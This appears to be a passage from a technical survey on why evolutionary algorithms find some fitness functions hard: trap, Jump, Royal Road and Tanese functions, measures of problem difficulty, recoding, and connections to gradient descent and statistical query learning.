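Schema averages and Walsh coefficients show whether the evidence points toward the best string, but not how long a search takes to find it. Researchers often study this with trap functions, which are simple enough for exact calculations. They usually measure running time, the number of strings an algorithm scores before it first tries the best one.

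### The shape of a trap

A trap function depends only on a string's unitation, which is its number of 1s. Yang credits the first trap functions to David Ackley, who published them in 1987. For a string of k bits with u 1s, the score is

(a ÷ z) × (z − u) if u is at most z, and

(b ÷ (k − z)) × (u − z) if u is greater than z.

Here a is the score of the string of all 0s, b is the higher score of the string of all 1s, and z is the number of 1s at which the slope changes. As the number of 1s grows, the score falls from a to zero and then climbs to b.

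Laredo, Fernandes and colleagues (2009), in *Improving Genetic Algorithms Performance via Deterministic Population Shrinkage*, set a and z to k − 1 and b to k. With four bits, this gives a standard test function:

| Number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Each of the first three 1s costs a point, and the fourth gains four.

Comparing every pair of competing schemata becomes laborious for longer strings. Deb and Goldberg found a shortcut for functions of unitation, which Deb and colleagues restate. If f(u) is the score of a string with u 1s and the string of all 1s is best, three conditions together guarantee deception:

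- f(k) is greater than f(0).
- f(0) + f(1) is greater than f(k) + f(k − 1).
- For every i from 1 to k/2, f(i) is at least as large as f(j) for each j above i and up to k − i.

The second condition compares schemata that leave a single bit free. In the four-bit case, 000\* contains one string with no 1s and one with a single 1, so its average is (f(0) + f(1))/2. The average of 111\* is (f(3) + f(4))/2. The best string, 1111, makes up half of 111\*, so a higher average for the schema of 0s is hardest to achieve in this comparison.

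| Trap | Scores, from no 1s to all 1s | f(0) + f(1) | f(k) + f(k − 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits | 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 2 | Not deceptive |
| Three bits | 2, 1, 0, 3 | 3 | 3 | Borderline |
| Four bits | 3, 2, 1, 0, 4 | 5 | 4 | Deceptive |

Laredo and colleagues classify the three functions in the same way. On the three-bit trap, the all-0 and all-1 schemata have equal average scores with one or two bits fixed, so lowering the best score even slightly would make the function deceptive. On the four-bit trap, the 0s average 1.5 against 1.125 for the 1s with one bit fixed, 2 against 1.25 with two, and 2.5 against 2 with three. A policy gradient that starts with independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, would also move toward the 0s on this trap.

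Like the toxin-and-pump example, the two-bit trap is fully easy but still has a local optimum, at 00.

### Waiting for one lucky mutation

A concatenated trap function divides a string into m blocks of k bits, scores each block as a separate trap, and adds the scores. Each block can settle at all 0s or all 1s, so there are 2^m − 1 local optima besides the best string, as *A Multifactorial Optimization Paradigm for Linkage Tree Genetic Algorithm* (2020) notes. A hill climber that always takes the best single flip solves a four-bit block only from the 5 of 16 starting patterns with at least three 1s, so it solves ten such blocks from about one random start in 113,000.

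Mutation can escape a local optimum by flipping several bits at once. The simplest algorithm that does this is the (1+1) EA, which keeps a single parent string. It copies the parent, flips each of the copy's n bits with probability 1/n, and replaces the parent if the copy scores at least as high. *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)* (Qiao, 2024) shows that the (1+1) EA's expected running time on concatenated traps is at most of order (ln m)(mk)^k.

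The proof divides the run into two stages. In the first, some blocks still contain both 0s and 1s. Changing a single 1 to 0 in such a block raises the score, so this stage takes only about mk ln(mk) tries. In the second, every block is all 0s or all 1s, and the algorithm has to flip all k bits of an all-0 block together. The chance of doing this to a given block in one try, without changing any other bits, is about 1/(e(mk)^k). If s blocks are trapped, the chance that one of them escapes is s times as high, so each escape tends to take longer than the one before. Adding the waits for m trapped blocks, then m − 1, and so on down to one gives the factor ln m.

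With ten four-bit blocks, the mutation rate is 1/40. The chance of flipping one given trapped block and nothing else is (1/40)^4 × (39/40)^36, so escaping that block takes about 6.4 million tries on average. If all ten blocks are trapped, escaping them one at a time takes about 19 million tries. A mutation rate of 1/10 would reduce the average for a given block to about 440,000 tries, because flipping the four right bits becomes 256 times as likely, while leaving the other 36 alone becomes only about 18 times less likely. If the blocks' positions were known, solving them separately would take 160 evaluations.

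### Learning which bits belong together

Linkage learning means trying to infer from scored strings which bits belong together, so that an algorithm can move them as a unit. GOMEA, the main subject of Qiao's paper, works with a list of these groups. For each group in turn, it copies that group's bits from a randomly chosen donor into the current string and keeps the change only if the score rises. When the groups match the blocks, the algorithm never loses a solved block, because replacing it with anything else would lower the score.

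The population then needs only one solved copy of each block, and the copies can come from different strings. A random four-bit block is 1111 with probability 1/16. Among 160 random strings, the chance that any of the ten blocks has no solved copy is less than one in 2,000. Qiao's bound for spreading and combining the solved blocks is of order m³2^k, which is 16,000 in this example, ignoring constant factors. The term (mk)^k disappears because the algorithm no longer relies on mutation to flip a whole block.

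Wrong groups remove this protection. Qiao gives an example with three-bit traps in which one group covers two blocks. The current string has 111 011 in those positions, which scores 3, and the donor has 000 000, which scores 4, so the algorithm accepts the donor's bits and loses a solved block. In an experiment with six four-bit blocks, Qiao also tested a genetic algorithm whose crossover ignored the groups. At one population size, the genetic algorithm found the best string in only about half the runs, even with a limit ten times as high as GOMEA's.

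Qiao's proof assumes that the algorithm receives the correct groups. *iBOA* (2008) tests a method that has to infer them, using concatenated traps of four and five bits. In *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution*, Ondas, Pelikan and Sastry examined two methods that evolve small programs without linkage learning. Both scaled well on a problem whose components contributed independently, but the number of evaluations appeared to grow exponentially on a version with three-bit traps.

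Direct tests can also reveal which bits interact. In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) constructed a problem on a hidden ring of n vertices, where n is even. Each bit determines whether one vertex is selected, and the goal is to select as many vertices as possible without selecting two neighbors. A valid selection scores n plus the number of vertices selected, and an invalid one scores only the number selected. Nearly all random selections are invalid, and adding vertices to an invalid selection raises its score until the whole ring is selected. Every other selection that scores at least as well leaves out at least half the vertices, so the (1+1) EA needs exponential time.

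Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 designed an algorithm for this problem that needs at most order n² evaluations. The algorithm selects two vertices at a time, and a score of 2 shows they are neighbors. Once it has reconstructed the ring, it selects every second vertex. The model also proved the bound in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

### Jump functions

A Jump function has a narrow valley just before the best string. With 40 bits and a gap of four, the score rises from 4 to 40 as the number of 1s increases from 0 to 36. It then drops to 3, 2 and 1 for strings with 37, 38 and 39 1s, and the string of all 1s has the highest score. Only 10,700 of the roughly one trillion strings lie in the valley, so low-order schema averages favor 1 in every position. But once the (1+1) EA has 36 1s, it must flip the last four 0s together, which takes about 6.4 million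 tries on average, the same as escaping a four-bit trap. The wait depends on how many bits must change at once, even when the low-order averages favor the best string.

For a gap of k, Lehre gives the running time of typical evolutionary algorithms as order n^k. Crossover can reduce this. Eremeev and Topchii (2026), in *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1 + (λ, λ)) GA Escape Time*, study an algorithm that makes a batch of heavily mutated copies and crosses the best one with the parent. A copy that gains all k missing 1s also has many harmful changes, but crossover can restore the parent's bits in those positions. With well-chosen settings, the escape time is about (n/k)^(k/2) times a factor that grows at most exponentially with k. For a fixed gap, that is roughly the square root of the usual time.

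### DeceptiveLeadingBlocks

Lehre and Nguyen introduced the DeceptiveLeadingBlocks function in 2019. It divides a bit string into two-bit blocks, which a search must solve from left to right. Each solved block (11) at the start of the string adds two points. The first unsolved block adds one point if it is 00 and nothing if it is 01 or 10. Later blocks don't count. A search can therefore get stuck whenever the next block is 00, which can happen many times.

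Despite its name, this function is fully easy in Liepins and Vose's sense. Its blocks are two-bit traps, and solving one also lets the next block count, so every schema contest favors the 1s. Running times still vary enormously:

| Algorithm | Running time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (1+1) EA | Order n³ | Must flip both bits of a trapped block together |
| UMDA, small samples | At least exponential in the sample size | Chance fixes some bits at the wrong value |
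| UMDA, large samples | At most order n² log n | Each bit stays undecided until its block counts |
| Metropolis algorithm | Order n² | Accepts a small loss and changes one bit at a time |
| Significance-based compact genetic algorithm | At most order n log n | Combines evidence from many strings before fixing a bit |

In *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory*, Wang, Zheng and Doerr (2021) proved that any algorithm that keeps one string, never accepts a lower score, and treats all positions and both bit values alike needs at least order n³ tries. Such an algorithm takes order n² tries to flip two particular bits, and it has to do this for order n blocks.

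The Metropolis algorithm also keeps one string, but it sometimes accepts a worse one, though it is less likely to accept larger losses. Changing 00 to 01 loses one point, and a second flip completes the block. Each flip takes order n tries, so the total for all blocks is order n². A single flip that breaks a solved block loses at least two points, and more if later solved blocks stop counting. A suitable temperature therefore allows the useful losses and makes the harmful ones rarer.

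The UMDA (univariate marginal distribution algorithm) stores, for each bit, the probability that it is 1. In each round it samples strings from these probabilities, selects the best ones, and sets each probability to the share of 1s among them. Later blocks don't affect the score at first, so their probabilities drift at random. This drift is stronger when samples are small. If a block's probabilities have drifted toward 0 by the time it starts to count, 00 is common and 11 is rare. *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Mechanism for Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) reports that the running time is exponential in the sample size when samples are small relative to n. With samples of order n log n or more, the running time is at most about half the sample size times n.

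The significance-based algorithm avoids drift by changing a bit's probability only when it has enough evidence. Suppose it samples two random strings whose earlier blocks are solved. The higher-scoring string has a 1 in a given position of the next block 56% of the time, so the evidence favors 1, the correct value. For a four-bit trap block, the figure would be 43%, and the algorithm would learn the wrong value. Its fast runtime therefore depends on the function being easy, and it holds only for very long strings. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the Metropolis algorithm was clearly the fastest at reasonable problem sizes.

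### Local search during a lifetime

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that what animals learn during their lives can guide evolution, even if their offspring don't inherit it. Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, tested this idea on DeceptiveLeadingBlocks with blocks of any fixed length k. They compared the standard (1+1) EA, the Darwinian version, with two variants that improve each new string by hill climbing. The Lamarckian variant keeps the improved string. The Baldwinian variant keeps the original string but gives it the improved string's score.

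The numbers of iterations are of order n^(k+1), n^k and n², respectively. With four-bit blocks, the Darwinian version has to flip all four bits of a trapped block at once, while the Lamarckian version needs to flip only three because hill climbing flips the fourth.

In the Baldwinian version, hill climbing from a block with no 1s, one 1 or two 1s always leads back to 0000. These patterns therefore all receive the same score, so the algorithm can drift among them. From two 1s, a single flip can produce a third, and hill climbing then reaches 1111. Hill climbing thus turns the valley into a plateau, which takes only order n iterations to cross, whatever the block length.

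If each hill-climbing step requires n evaluations, however, the Baldwinian version needs on the order of n⁴ evaluations in total, compared with n^(k+1) for the Darwinian version. The Baldwinian version is then slower for two-bit blocks, equally fast for three-bit blocks, and faster for blocks of four or more bits.

Benito and colleagues also tried full populations on finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edges between them. On one collection of large random graphs, the sets contained 42.1 vertices on average with the Baldwinian method, 37.8 with the Lamarckian and 30.7 with the Darwinian. The local search in this experiment repaired invalid sets, while the Darwinian method had to avoid them without that help, so escapes from local optima don't explain all of the differences.

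### Wide valleys and deep valleys

A valley's width is the number of bits that must change to cross it, and its depth is how far the score falls along the way. Oliveto, Paixao and colleagues (2018), in *How to escape local optima in black box optimisation*, varied the two separately. The running time of the (1+1) EA depended mainly on width because the algorithm crosses a valley in a single jump, so the scores in between don't matter. The Metropolis algorithm and a similar model from population genetics walk through the valley, and their running times depended mainly on depth. On the standard trap function, a longer block makes the valley both wider and deeper.

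According to *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, an evolving population on a peak surrounded by several valleys will most likely leave through the narrowest one, even if another is shallower. Some members remain on the peak and compete with those in the valley, so a lineage in the valley has little time to cross it. The Metropolis algorithm can also move to worse strings, but it has only one string, which faces no such competition after it leaves the peak.

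The method of selecting parents can weaken this competition. *Escaping Local Optima with Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* analyzes an algorithm that doesn't automatically keep its best strings. It chooses each parent by drawing three strings at random and taking the best. At suitable mutation rates, a small group stays on the local optimum while the rest explore the valley. On one class of problems, this algorithm needs only polynomial time, while one that always keeps its best strings almost certainly needs exponential time. However, an algorithm that discards the old parents but still selects only the top-scoring offspring gains nothing on Jump.

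## How well deception predicts failure

By the early 1990s, researchers commonly called deceptive problems "GA-hard" (hard for a genetic algorithm) and problems without deception "GA-easy". The labels imply that a problem's schema averages predict how well the algorithm will perform on it. Experiments soon showed genetic algorithms failing on functions whose averages pointed toward the best string.

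### Tanese's functions

In a 1989 dissertation, Reiko Tanese built test functions directly from Walsh coefficients. Each function had 32 bits and 32 terms. Every term in a function multiplied the signs of the same number of randomly chosen bits, either 4, 8, 16 or 20. Tanese then picked a random string and set the sign of each coefficient so that every term was positive for that string, which made that string the best one. Functions with fewer bits per term were supposed to be easier.

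The genetic algorithm did badly on all the functions. Forrest and Mitchell report that it solved only 3 of 64 functions with four-bit terms in five attempts each, while hill climbing from repeated random starts solved 23. On functions with eight-bit terms, neither method ever found the best string. The genetic algorithm often did better when Tanese split its population of 256 into many small groups that evolved separately.

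Forrest and Mitchell proved that these functions cannot be fully or consistently deceptive. A schema's average includes only the terms for which it fixes every bit, and the best string makes all those terms positive. So the schema containing the best string has the highest average in every contest, though it may tie with others.

To find the real cause, they ran 20 functions with eight-bit terms under several conditions:

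| Method | String length | Average best score, as % of optimum | Runs that found the best string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 32 | 88.1 | 0 of 20 |
| Same, without crossover | 32 | 88.4 | 0 of 20 |
| Same, each term's bits within 10 adjacent positions | 32 | 92.3 | 0 of 20 |
| Hill climbing | 32 | 95.4 | 0 of 20 |
| Genetic algorithm | 128 | 99.97 | 19 of 20 |
| Same, without crossover | 128 | 99.85 | 17 of 20 |
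| Hill climbing | 128 | 100 | 20 of 20 |

Longer strings helped most because they reduced the overlap between terms. Suppose one term is s₁s₂ and another is s₂s₃, both with positive coefficients. Both are positive only if all three bits are equal, so a search has to get three bits right together even though each term contains only two. On average, each bit belongs to eight terms in a 32-bit string, which ties nearly all the bits to one another, but to only two terms in a 128-bit string. On the short strings, the population usually found its best string by about generation 30 and then stopped improving, because correcting one term upset others. Small separate groups settled on different strings, and the best of these was often better than what one large population found.

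A second cause was that schemata fixing fewer than eight bits provided no information about which values were better. Such a schema leaves a free bit in every term, so its average is zero whichever values it fixes. Crossover therefore has no good low-order schemata to combine, and switching it off made no significant difference.

The difficulty also depends on the method of search. Each term specifies only whether the number of 1s among its bits must be even or odd, so anyone who knew the terms could find a best string by solving 32 linear equations modulo 2.

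### The Royal Road

The Royal Road functions were meant to suit a genetic algorithm. The simplest, R1, divides 64 bits into eight blocks of eight and gives 8 points for each block that contains only 1s. Every schema contest favors the 1s, and crossover can join finished blocks from different strings. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest compared a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers over 200 runs. The genetic algorithm needed an average of 61,334 evaluations, while random-mutation hill climbing, which flips one random bit and keeps the result unless the score falls, needed an average of 6,179. The other two hill climbers, which move only when the score rises, never succeeded within 256,000 evaluations.

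The winning hill climber does well because it can accept flips that leave the score unchanged. Flips inside an unfinished block usually do, so the block keeps changing at random until it happens to contain eight 1s. This takes about 301 flips within the block, or 2,410 flips overall, since only one flip in eight lands in that block. Waiting for the slowest of eight blocks multiplies the time by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8 ≈ 2.72, which gives 6,549 evaluations, close to the measured figure.

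Mitchell and colleagues attribute much of the genetic algorithm's slowness to hitchhiking. When a string first completes a block, many of its other bits are still 0. Selection copies the whole string, so those 0s spread along with the finished block, and the 1s that other blocks need can disappear from the population. The researchers also analyzed an idealized algorithm that detects finished blocks, saves them and combines them immediately. It would need only about 700 evaluations, but it has to be given the blocks in advance.

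The evidence in R1's schema averages is also weak. Strings with a 1 in a given position average 0.281 points and those with a 0 average 0.219, but individual scores are multiples of 8. A difference in averages can favor the correct bit and still be too small to show up in a population's scores.

Belding (2001), in *Potholes on the Royal Road*, made a similar function harder for hill climbers by adding small penalties. Once a block is complete, setting certain bits of the neighboring block to 1 lowers the score by 0.1 points, although completing that block raises it by much more. The penalties stopped the random-mutation hill climber, while the genetic algorithm still did well. But a hill climber that accepted losses of that size beat the genetic algorithm again.

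Forrest and Mitchell concluded that deception is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a problem hard for a genetic algorithm. Tanese's functions and the Royal Road are hard without being deceptive, and genetic algorithms can easily solve many deceptive problems, such as those where the deception is slight. Forrest and Mitchell also questioned the emphasis on finding the single best string. On Goldberg's three-bit function, an algorithm that is led to the wrong string still scores 28 out of 30, which would be good enough for many applications.

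### Averages in a changing population

Grefenstette (1992), in *Deception Considered Harmful*, criticized the assumption that a schema's average score over every possible string directs the search. Belding explains that a genetic algorithm responds to the schema's average among strings in the current population, which selection keeps changing. A schema may therefore be above average in one generation and below average later, even though no string's score has changed. Hitchhiking depends on this, because a 0 that is useless in itself scores well while it shares strings with a finished block.

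The effect can change which first bit selection favors on Goldberg's function. Over all strings, those that start with 0 have an average fitness of 19, and those that start with 1 average 11. But if 70% of the population has a 1 in the second position and, independently, 70% has a 1 in the third, strings that start with 0 average 12.6 and those that start with 1 average 16.0. Selection then favors 1, the correct value.

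The definitions describe the first step from a random population, and sometimes that step determines the rest. On Goldberg's function, one round of selection reduces the share of 1s to 43% in the second position and 47% in the third. If crossover then mixes the bits thoroughly, the average fitness becomes 20.4 for strings that start with 0 and 10.3 for strings that start with 1, so the gap grows from 8 points to about 10. The static averages predict failure here because the initial error reinforces itself, but on other functions later populations may correct it.

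In *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks*, Stephens and Waelbroeck (1997) restated the Schema Theorem in terms of "effective fitness", which accounts for crossover and mutation as well as selection. Schemata with above-average effective fitness receive exponentially more trials. But effective fitness depends on the current population, so it describes a run in progress and cannot replace a forecast made from the function alone.

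### Fitness distance correlation

In 1995, Jones and Forrest, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, proposed a measure that doesn't use schemata. It is the ordinary correlation between a string's score f and its distance d from the nearest best string, where distance is usually the number of bits that differ:

r = average of (f − f̄)(d − d̄) ÷ (s_f × s_d)

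Here f̄ and d̄ are the averages of the scores and distances, and s_f and s_d are their standard deviations. A negative r means that scores tend to rise toward the best string. Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, lists the classes:

| Correlation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| −0.15 or lower | Easy |
| Between −0.15 and 0.15 | Difficult, unless a plot of score against distance shows a revealing pattern |
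| 0.15 or higher | Misleading |

For Goldberg's function, r = 3.5 ÷ (12.45 × 0.87), or about 0.32, which puts it in the misleading class. For R1, r is about −0.18, barely inside the easy class. Jones and Forrest report that the measure correctly identified easy deceptive problems and difficult non-deceptive ones, and that it was consistent with the surprising results on the Tanese and Royal Road functions.

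When there is one best string, however, r contains less information than it appears to. The distance is a sum of one term per bit, so only the single-bit Walsh coefficients affect the numerator. For Goldberg's function these are 4, 2 and 1, and half their sum is the 3.5 in the calculation above. Interactions between bits affect r only by increasing the spread of the scores. The measure combines the order-one schema contests into one number and leaves out higher-order contests.

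Altenberg constructed a function that exploits this gap. The score depends on how many times a string switches between 0 and 1. For example, 00001111 has one switch and 01010101 has seven. Fewer switches are better, after an adjustment for the number expected at each distance from the best string, 11111111. Flipping every bit leaves the number of switches unchanged, so neither value of any bit is better on average and r is practically zero. The plot of score against distance shows no useful pattern either, so the measure predicts difficulty.

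A genetic algorithm with single-point crossover and no mutation nevertheless solved the 24-bit version in every run. On 50 bits it succeeded in 41% of runs, after about a million evaluations on average, or roughly a billionth of the number of possible strings. A 50-bit "needle in a haystack" function, on which one string scores 1 and all others score 0, also has a correlation of practically zero, but any method that never repeats a string needs about 560 trillion evaluations on average to find the needle if its position is random.

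Crossover makes Altenberg's function easy because one cut can remove a switch between 0 and 1 while changing many bits at once. When Altenberg measured distance by the number of switches, its correlation with fitness became clearly negative. With mutation alone, the algorithm easily reached strings with one half all 0s and the other all 1s, but not the best string.

Errors also occur outside the middle class. *On Classifications of Fitness Functions* (Jansen, 1999) discusses a ridge function whose best string is all 1s. Most strings score higher the fewer 1s they have, so their scores rise with distance from the best string and r is close to +1. But each additional 1 raises the score along a path of strings that starts 000…, 100…, 110…. A hill climber first reaches the string of all 0s, then follows this path to the best string, taking at most on the order of n² steps. The function is deceptive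 at low orders and misleading by this measure, yet easy to optimize.

Epistasis variance has a similar weakness. Jansen compares a function that scores 1 on two complementary strings and 0 everywhere else with its inverse, which scores 0 on those two strings and 1 everywhere else. The two functions have the same epistasis variance. With 20 bits, random search needs about 524,000 tries on average to maximize the first, while almost any string maximizes the second.

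### Distance measured in running time

He, Chen and Yao (2012), in *On the Easiest and Hardest Fitness Functions*, found a setting in which deception does guarantee maximum difficulty. They studied versions of the (1+1) EA that accept only strictly better strings, and compared functions that share the same best strings. They defined a string's distance from the optimum as the expected number of tries the algorithm needs to get there from that string. If non-optimal strings always score lower the closer they are to the optimum in this sense, no function in the class takes longer to optimize. This result does not hold if distance is measured by the number of differing bits instead.

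One of their examples has two best strings, all 0s and all 1s, and gives every other string a score equal to its distance in bits from the nearer one. The scores therefore lead the algorithm toward strings with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. With 20 bits and a mutation rate of 1/20, it then needs about 8.6 trillion tries to jump to either optimum. With a mutation rate of 1/2, each new string is random, so the deceptive scores don't affect the search, which takes about 524,000 tries on any function with the same two best strings.

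He and colleagues also proved that the easiest function for one algorithm can be the hardest for another with a different mutation rule, so calling a function hard without naming the optimizer is misleading. Their criterion is impractical for prediction because it requires the expected running time from every string.

No measure that takes little compute can predict difficulty for every function. Jansen shows this by comparing a constant function with a needle in a haystack. The first is solved immediately and the second is extremely hard, even though they differ at only one string. If there are 2^50 strings, a measure that samples a million of them has about one chance in a billion of including the one that differs. Knowing the function's formula doesn't remove the problem, because optimizing polynomials is NP-hard even when variables interact only in pairs. Predicting where a particular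 local search will stop from a given start can be even harder.

He, Reeves, Witt and Yao later proved that, if standard assumptions in complexity theory hold, no measure that runs in polynomial time can predict difficulty for all functions, even approximately. A measure could still work on a restricted class of functions, provided someone can establish that a given problem belongs to that class.

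### Changing the encoding

The rule that Liepins and Vose found for making their fully deceptive functions easy works by combining bits. Their three-bit function scores 5/6 with no 1s, 1/3 with one, 0 with two and 1 with three. The rule recodes it with sums modulo 2, which are 1 when an odd number of the added bits are 1. If the new bits are x₁, x₂ and x₃, the original bits are x₂ + x₃, x₁ + x₃ and x₁ + x₂ + x₃. This rule is linear and invertible, so each original string has exactly one new label:

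| New string | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original string | 000 | 111 | 101 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 110 | 001 |
| Score | 5/6 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

In the original encoding, strings with a 0 in any given position average 0.375 and those with a 1 average 0.333, so all three comparisons favor 0 even though the best string is 111. In the new encoding, the best string is 001. Strings with a 0 in the first or second position average 0.54, compared with 0.17 for those with a 1. In the third position, strings with a 1 average 0.50, compared with 0.21 for those with a 0. The order-two comparisons also favor 001, so the function is fully easy. Flipping the last bit in the new encoding flips all three original bits, so the old attractor and the best string are now one bit apart.

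Liepins and Vose proved that a linear recoding only rearranges the Walsh coefficients. In units of 1/48, the original coefficients are 1 for each single bit, 9 for each pair and −7 for the triple. After recoding, the single-bit coefficients are 9, 9 and −7. The triple interaction that made 111 best has become the effect of one bit, and the share of the variance due to single bits rises from 1% to 72%. Fitness distance correlation changes from 0.10 to −0.84. The original value is too low for the misleading class, even though the original function is fully deceptive.

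The benefit of recoding is less clear for longer strings. On the ten-bit function from the same family, the order-one averages differ by only about 0.002 after recoding, much less than the sampling error of about 0.03 in a random population of 100 strings. Altenberg notes that the correlation for a recoded function of this kind is zero, because scores rise toward the best string in half of the space and fall in the other half. A plot of score against distance therefore forms an X, a pattern that the correlation doesn't capture.

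Forrest and Mitchell think that finding a suitable recoding is usually intractable. There are 168 invertible linear recodings of three bits but about 10^270 of 30 bits, and there are far more nonlinear ones. A designer could choose a recoding by finding the large high-order interactions between bits and turning them into effects of single bits, but the scores needed to find those interactions would generally be enough to identify the best string already.

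## What carries over from mutation and selection to gradient descent

Schemata, Walsh coefficients and trap functions describe bit strings, whereas a neural network has continuous weights, and gradient descent changes all of them slightly at every step. Still, one theorem gives conditions under which evolutionary search and gradient descent follow the same path, and another identifies functions that neither can learn efficiently. Whether training can also get trapped is a separate question, and the evidence comes from the loss landscapes of neural networks.

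### Small mutations approximate gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied perhaps the simplest way to evolve a neural network. At each step, the algorithm adds an independent random number to every weight of a single network, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and compares the loss before and after. Under the Metropolis rule, it keeps every mutation that doesn't raise the loss, and keeps one that raises the loss by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ). Fewer harmful mutations survive when β is larger.

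The argument has four steps:

1. Any mutation and its exact opposite are equally likely.
2. If both are small, the loss is close to a straight slope over that distance, so one of them raises the loss by about as much as the other lowers it.
3. The algorithm always keeps the helpful one and sometimes rejects the harmful one, so the average movement is downhill.
4. Rejections are more frequent where the slope is steeper. Averaged over all possible mutations, the weights move by −(βσ²/2) times the gradient, which is a step of gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2.

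Suppose a network has one weight, the loss rises by 2 for each unit increase in it, β is 10, and every mutation is either +0.01 or −0.01. The algorithm always keeps the −0.01 mutation and keeps the +0.01 mutation about 82% of the time. The average change in the weight is −0.00091, while the formula gives −0.001. With mutations a tenth as large, the discrepancy falls from about 9% to 1%.

Individual runs are also noisy, and shrinking the mutations doesn't fix this, because it slows the downhill movement as much as it reduces the noise. At β = 1,000, single runs looked little like gradient descent, and only the average over 1,000 runs followed it. If the algorithm rejects every harmful mutation, the noise becomes negligible for small σ. The average step then still points down the gradient, but its length is about 0.4σ however steep the slope is.

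Whitelam and colleagues checked this stricter version on a network with 90 weights that learned a sine wave, and on one with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. In both cases, the average over many runs closely matched gradient descent, parameter by parameter. With mutations a thousand times larger, the deep network's average no longer matched closely. Mutation follows a gradient inefficiently. A random change to 7,489 parameters typically has a length of about 87σ, and on average less than 0.5% of that length is progress down the slope.

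In the limit of small mutations, evolutionary search loses much of what distinguished it from gradient descent. The (1+1) EA escapes a four-bit trap by flipping all four bits at once, but a vanishingly small mutation cannot jump across a valley. An algorithm that accepts some harmful mutations can still cross a valley in small steps, as the Metropolis algorithm does on bit strings, while one that rejects them all stays in its basin. The theorem also applies to a single network. Whitelam and colleagues note that methods with communicating populations or changing architectures don't reduce to simple gradient descent. Crossover falls outside the result too, since a child of two different parents can be far from both.

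### What correlations can reveal

The second theorem concerns how much a learner can find out about its target. In 2007 Leslie Valiant proposed a model in which an organism computes a yes-or-no function of its environment, such as whether to produce an enzyme at a given temperature and sugar level. An ideal function c gives the best response to each environment x. *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) defines the performance of an organism r as the average of r(x)c(x), where both functions take the values +1 and −1. Performance is 1 if r always agrees with c and 0 if it agrees half the time.

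In each generation, a mutation program produces a limited number of variants, and their performance is estimated from a sample of environments. The next organism is chosen at random from the variants that did clearly better than the parent or, if there are none, from those that did about equally well. A class of functions is evolvable if some efficient mutation program reaches nearly perfect performance on every target in the class, with the numbers of generations, variants and samples growing only polynomially with problem size.

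A correlational statistical query asks for the average of φ(x)c(x), where c is the target function and the learner chooses φ. The learner receives the answer to within a set tolerance and never sees individual examples. An organism's performance is such an average, so a learner with these queries can imitate selection. In 2008, Vitaly Feldman proved the converse, that a suitable mutation program can imitate any efficient algorithm that uses only these queries. The equivalence describes the best possible mutation scheme, which may be very sophisticated, so random changes to a genome may not do as well.

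A gradient of the squared error contains nearly the same information. If a network outputs h(x), the derivative of its average squared error with respect to a weight w is

2 × average of h(x) × ∂h(x)/∂w − 2 × average of c(x) × ∂h(x)/∂w

Only the second average depends on the target. It is a correlational query in which φ is ∂h/∂w, rescaled to a bounded range. One step of gradient descent therefore makes one query per weight, and a batch of B examples gives an estimate of each answer with an error of roughly 1/√B.

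In *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, Reyzin (2020) describes a similar split for yes-or-no targets. A general statistical query gives the learner the average of any bounded function of the input and its label. This average can always be computed from two averages that don't depend on the target and two correlations with the target. Restricting a learner to correlations therefore does not put it at a disadvantage when it knows the distribution of inputs, but the restriction does matter when one algorithm has to work for every distribution. Training on individual examples, especially repeated ones, can go beyond what either kind of query allows.

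Neither evolution in Valiant's model nor gradient descent that learns only through such queries can learn parity functions. A parity function multiplies the signs of a chosen set of input bits. The Walsh expansion used the same products to describe the scores of candidate solutions, but here they describe the function a network should learn. With n input bits there are 2^n parities, and on random inputs any two agree exactly half the time.

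The squares of a query's correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with it at or above the tolerance τ. If the answer is 0, the learner can rule out only those parities. For 50 bits and a tolerance of 0.01, each such query eliminates at most 10,000 of about 1.1 quadrillion parities, so finding the right one can take more than 100 billion queries. Yet about 60 random examples almost always identify the parity, because each gives a linear equation modulo 2, as with Tanese's functions.

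Parity isn't deceptive, however. A wrong parity has zero correlation with the right one, so it leads the search neither toward the target nor away from it. This lack of guidance makes large parities very hard for these methods to find.

Deception can depend on how the learner measures fitness and which variants it considers. In *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, Feldman (2010) proved that if fitness is measured by squared error, any class learnable by statistical queries on a known distribution can evolve without performance ever falling. If a hypothesis ψ is still far from the target f, a small set of functions contains some g whose average product with f − ψ is at least γ. Adding γg to ψ lowers the mean squared error by at least γ². The search therefore cannot get stuck far from f, because some variant is always better.

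This resembles the recoding that removed deception from Liepins and Vose's functions, and it has the same weakness. Constructing the right variants requires an algorithm that can already learn the class. The theorem does not guarantee that some small change to a network's weights will produce a suitable g.

Having enough information may not be sufficient either, as Heckendorn found with Walsh coefficients. Kanade constructed target functions that store, in part of their output, a coded list of examples that identifies the rest of the function. A learner can read the whole list with a modest number of correlational queries, but finding a function that fits it is intractable if small circuits are hard to learn, as cryptographers generally assume.

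### Local minima and saddles

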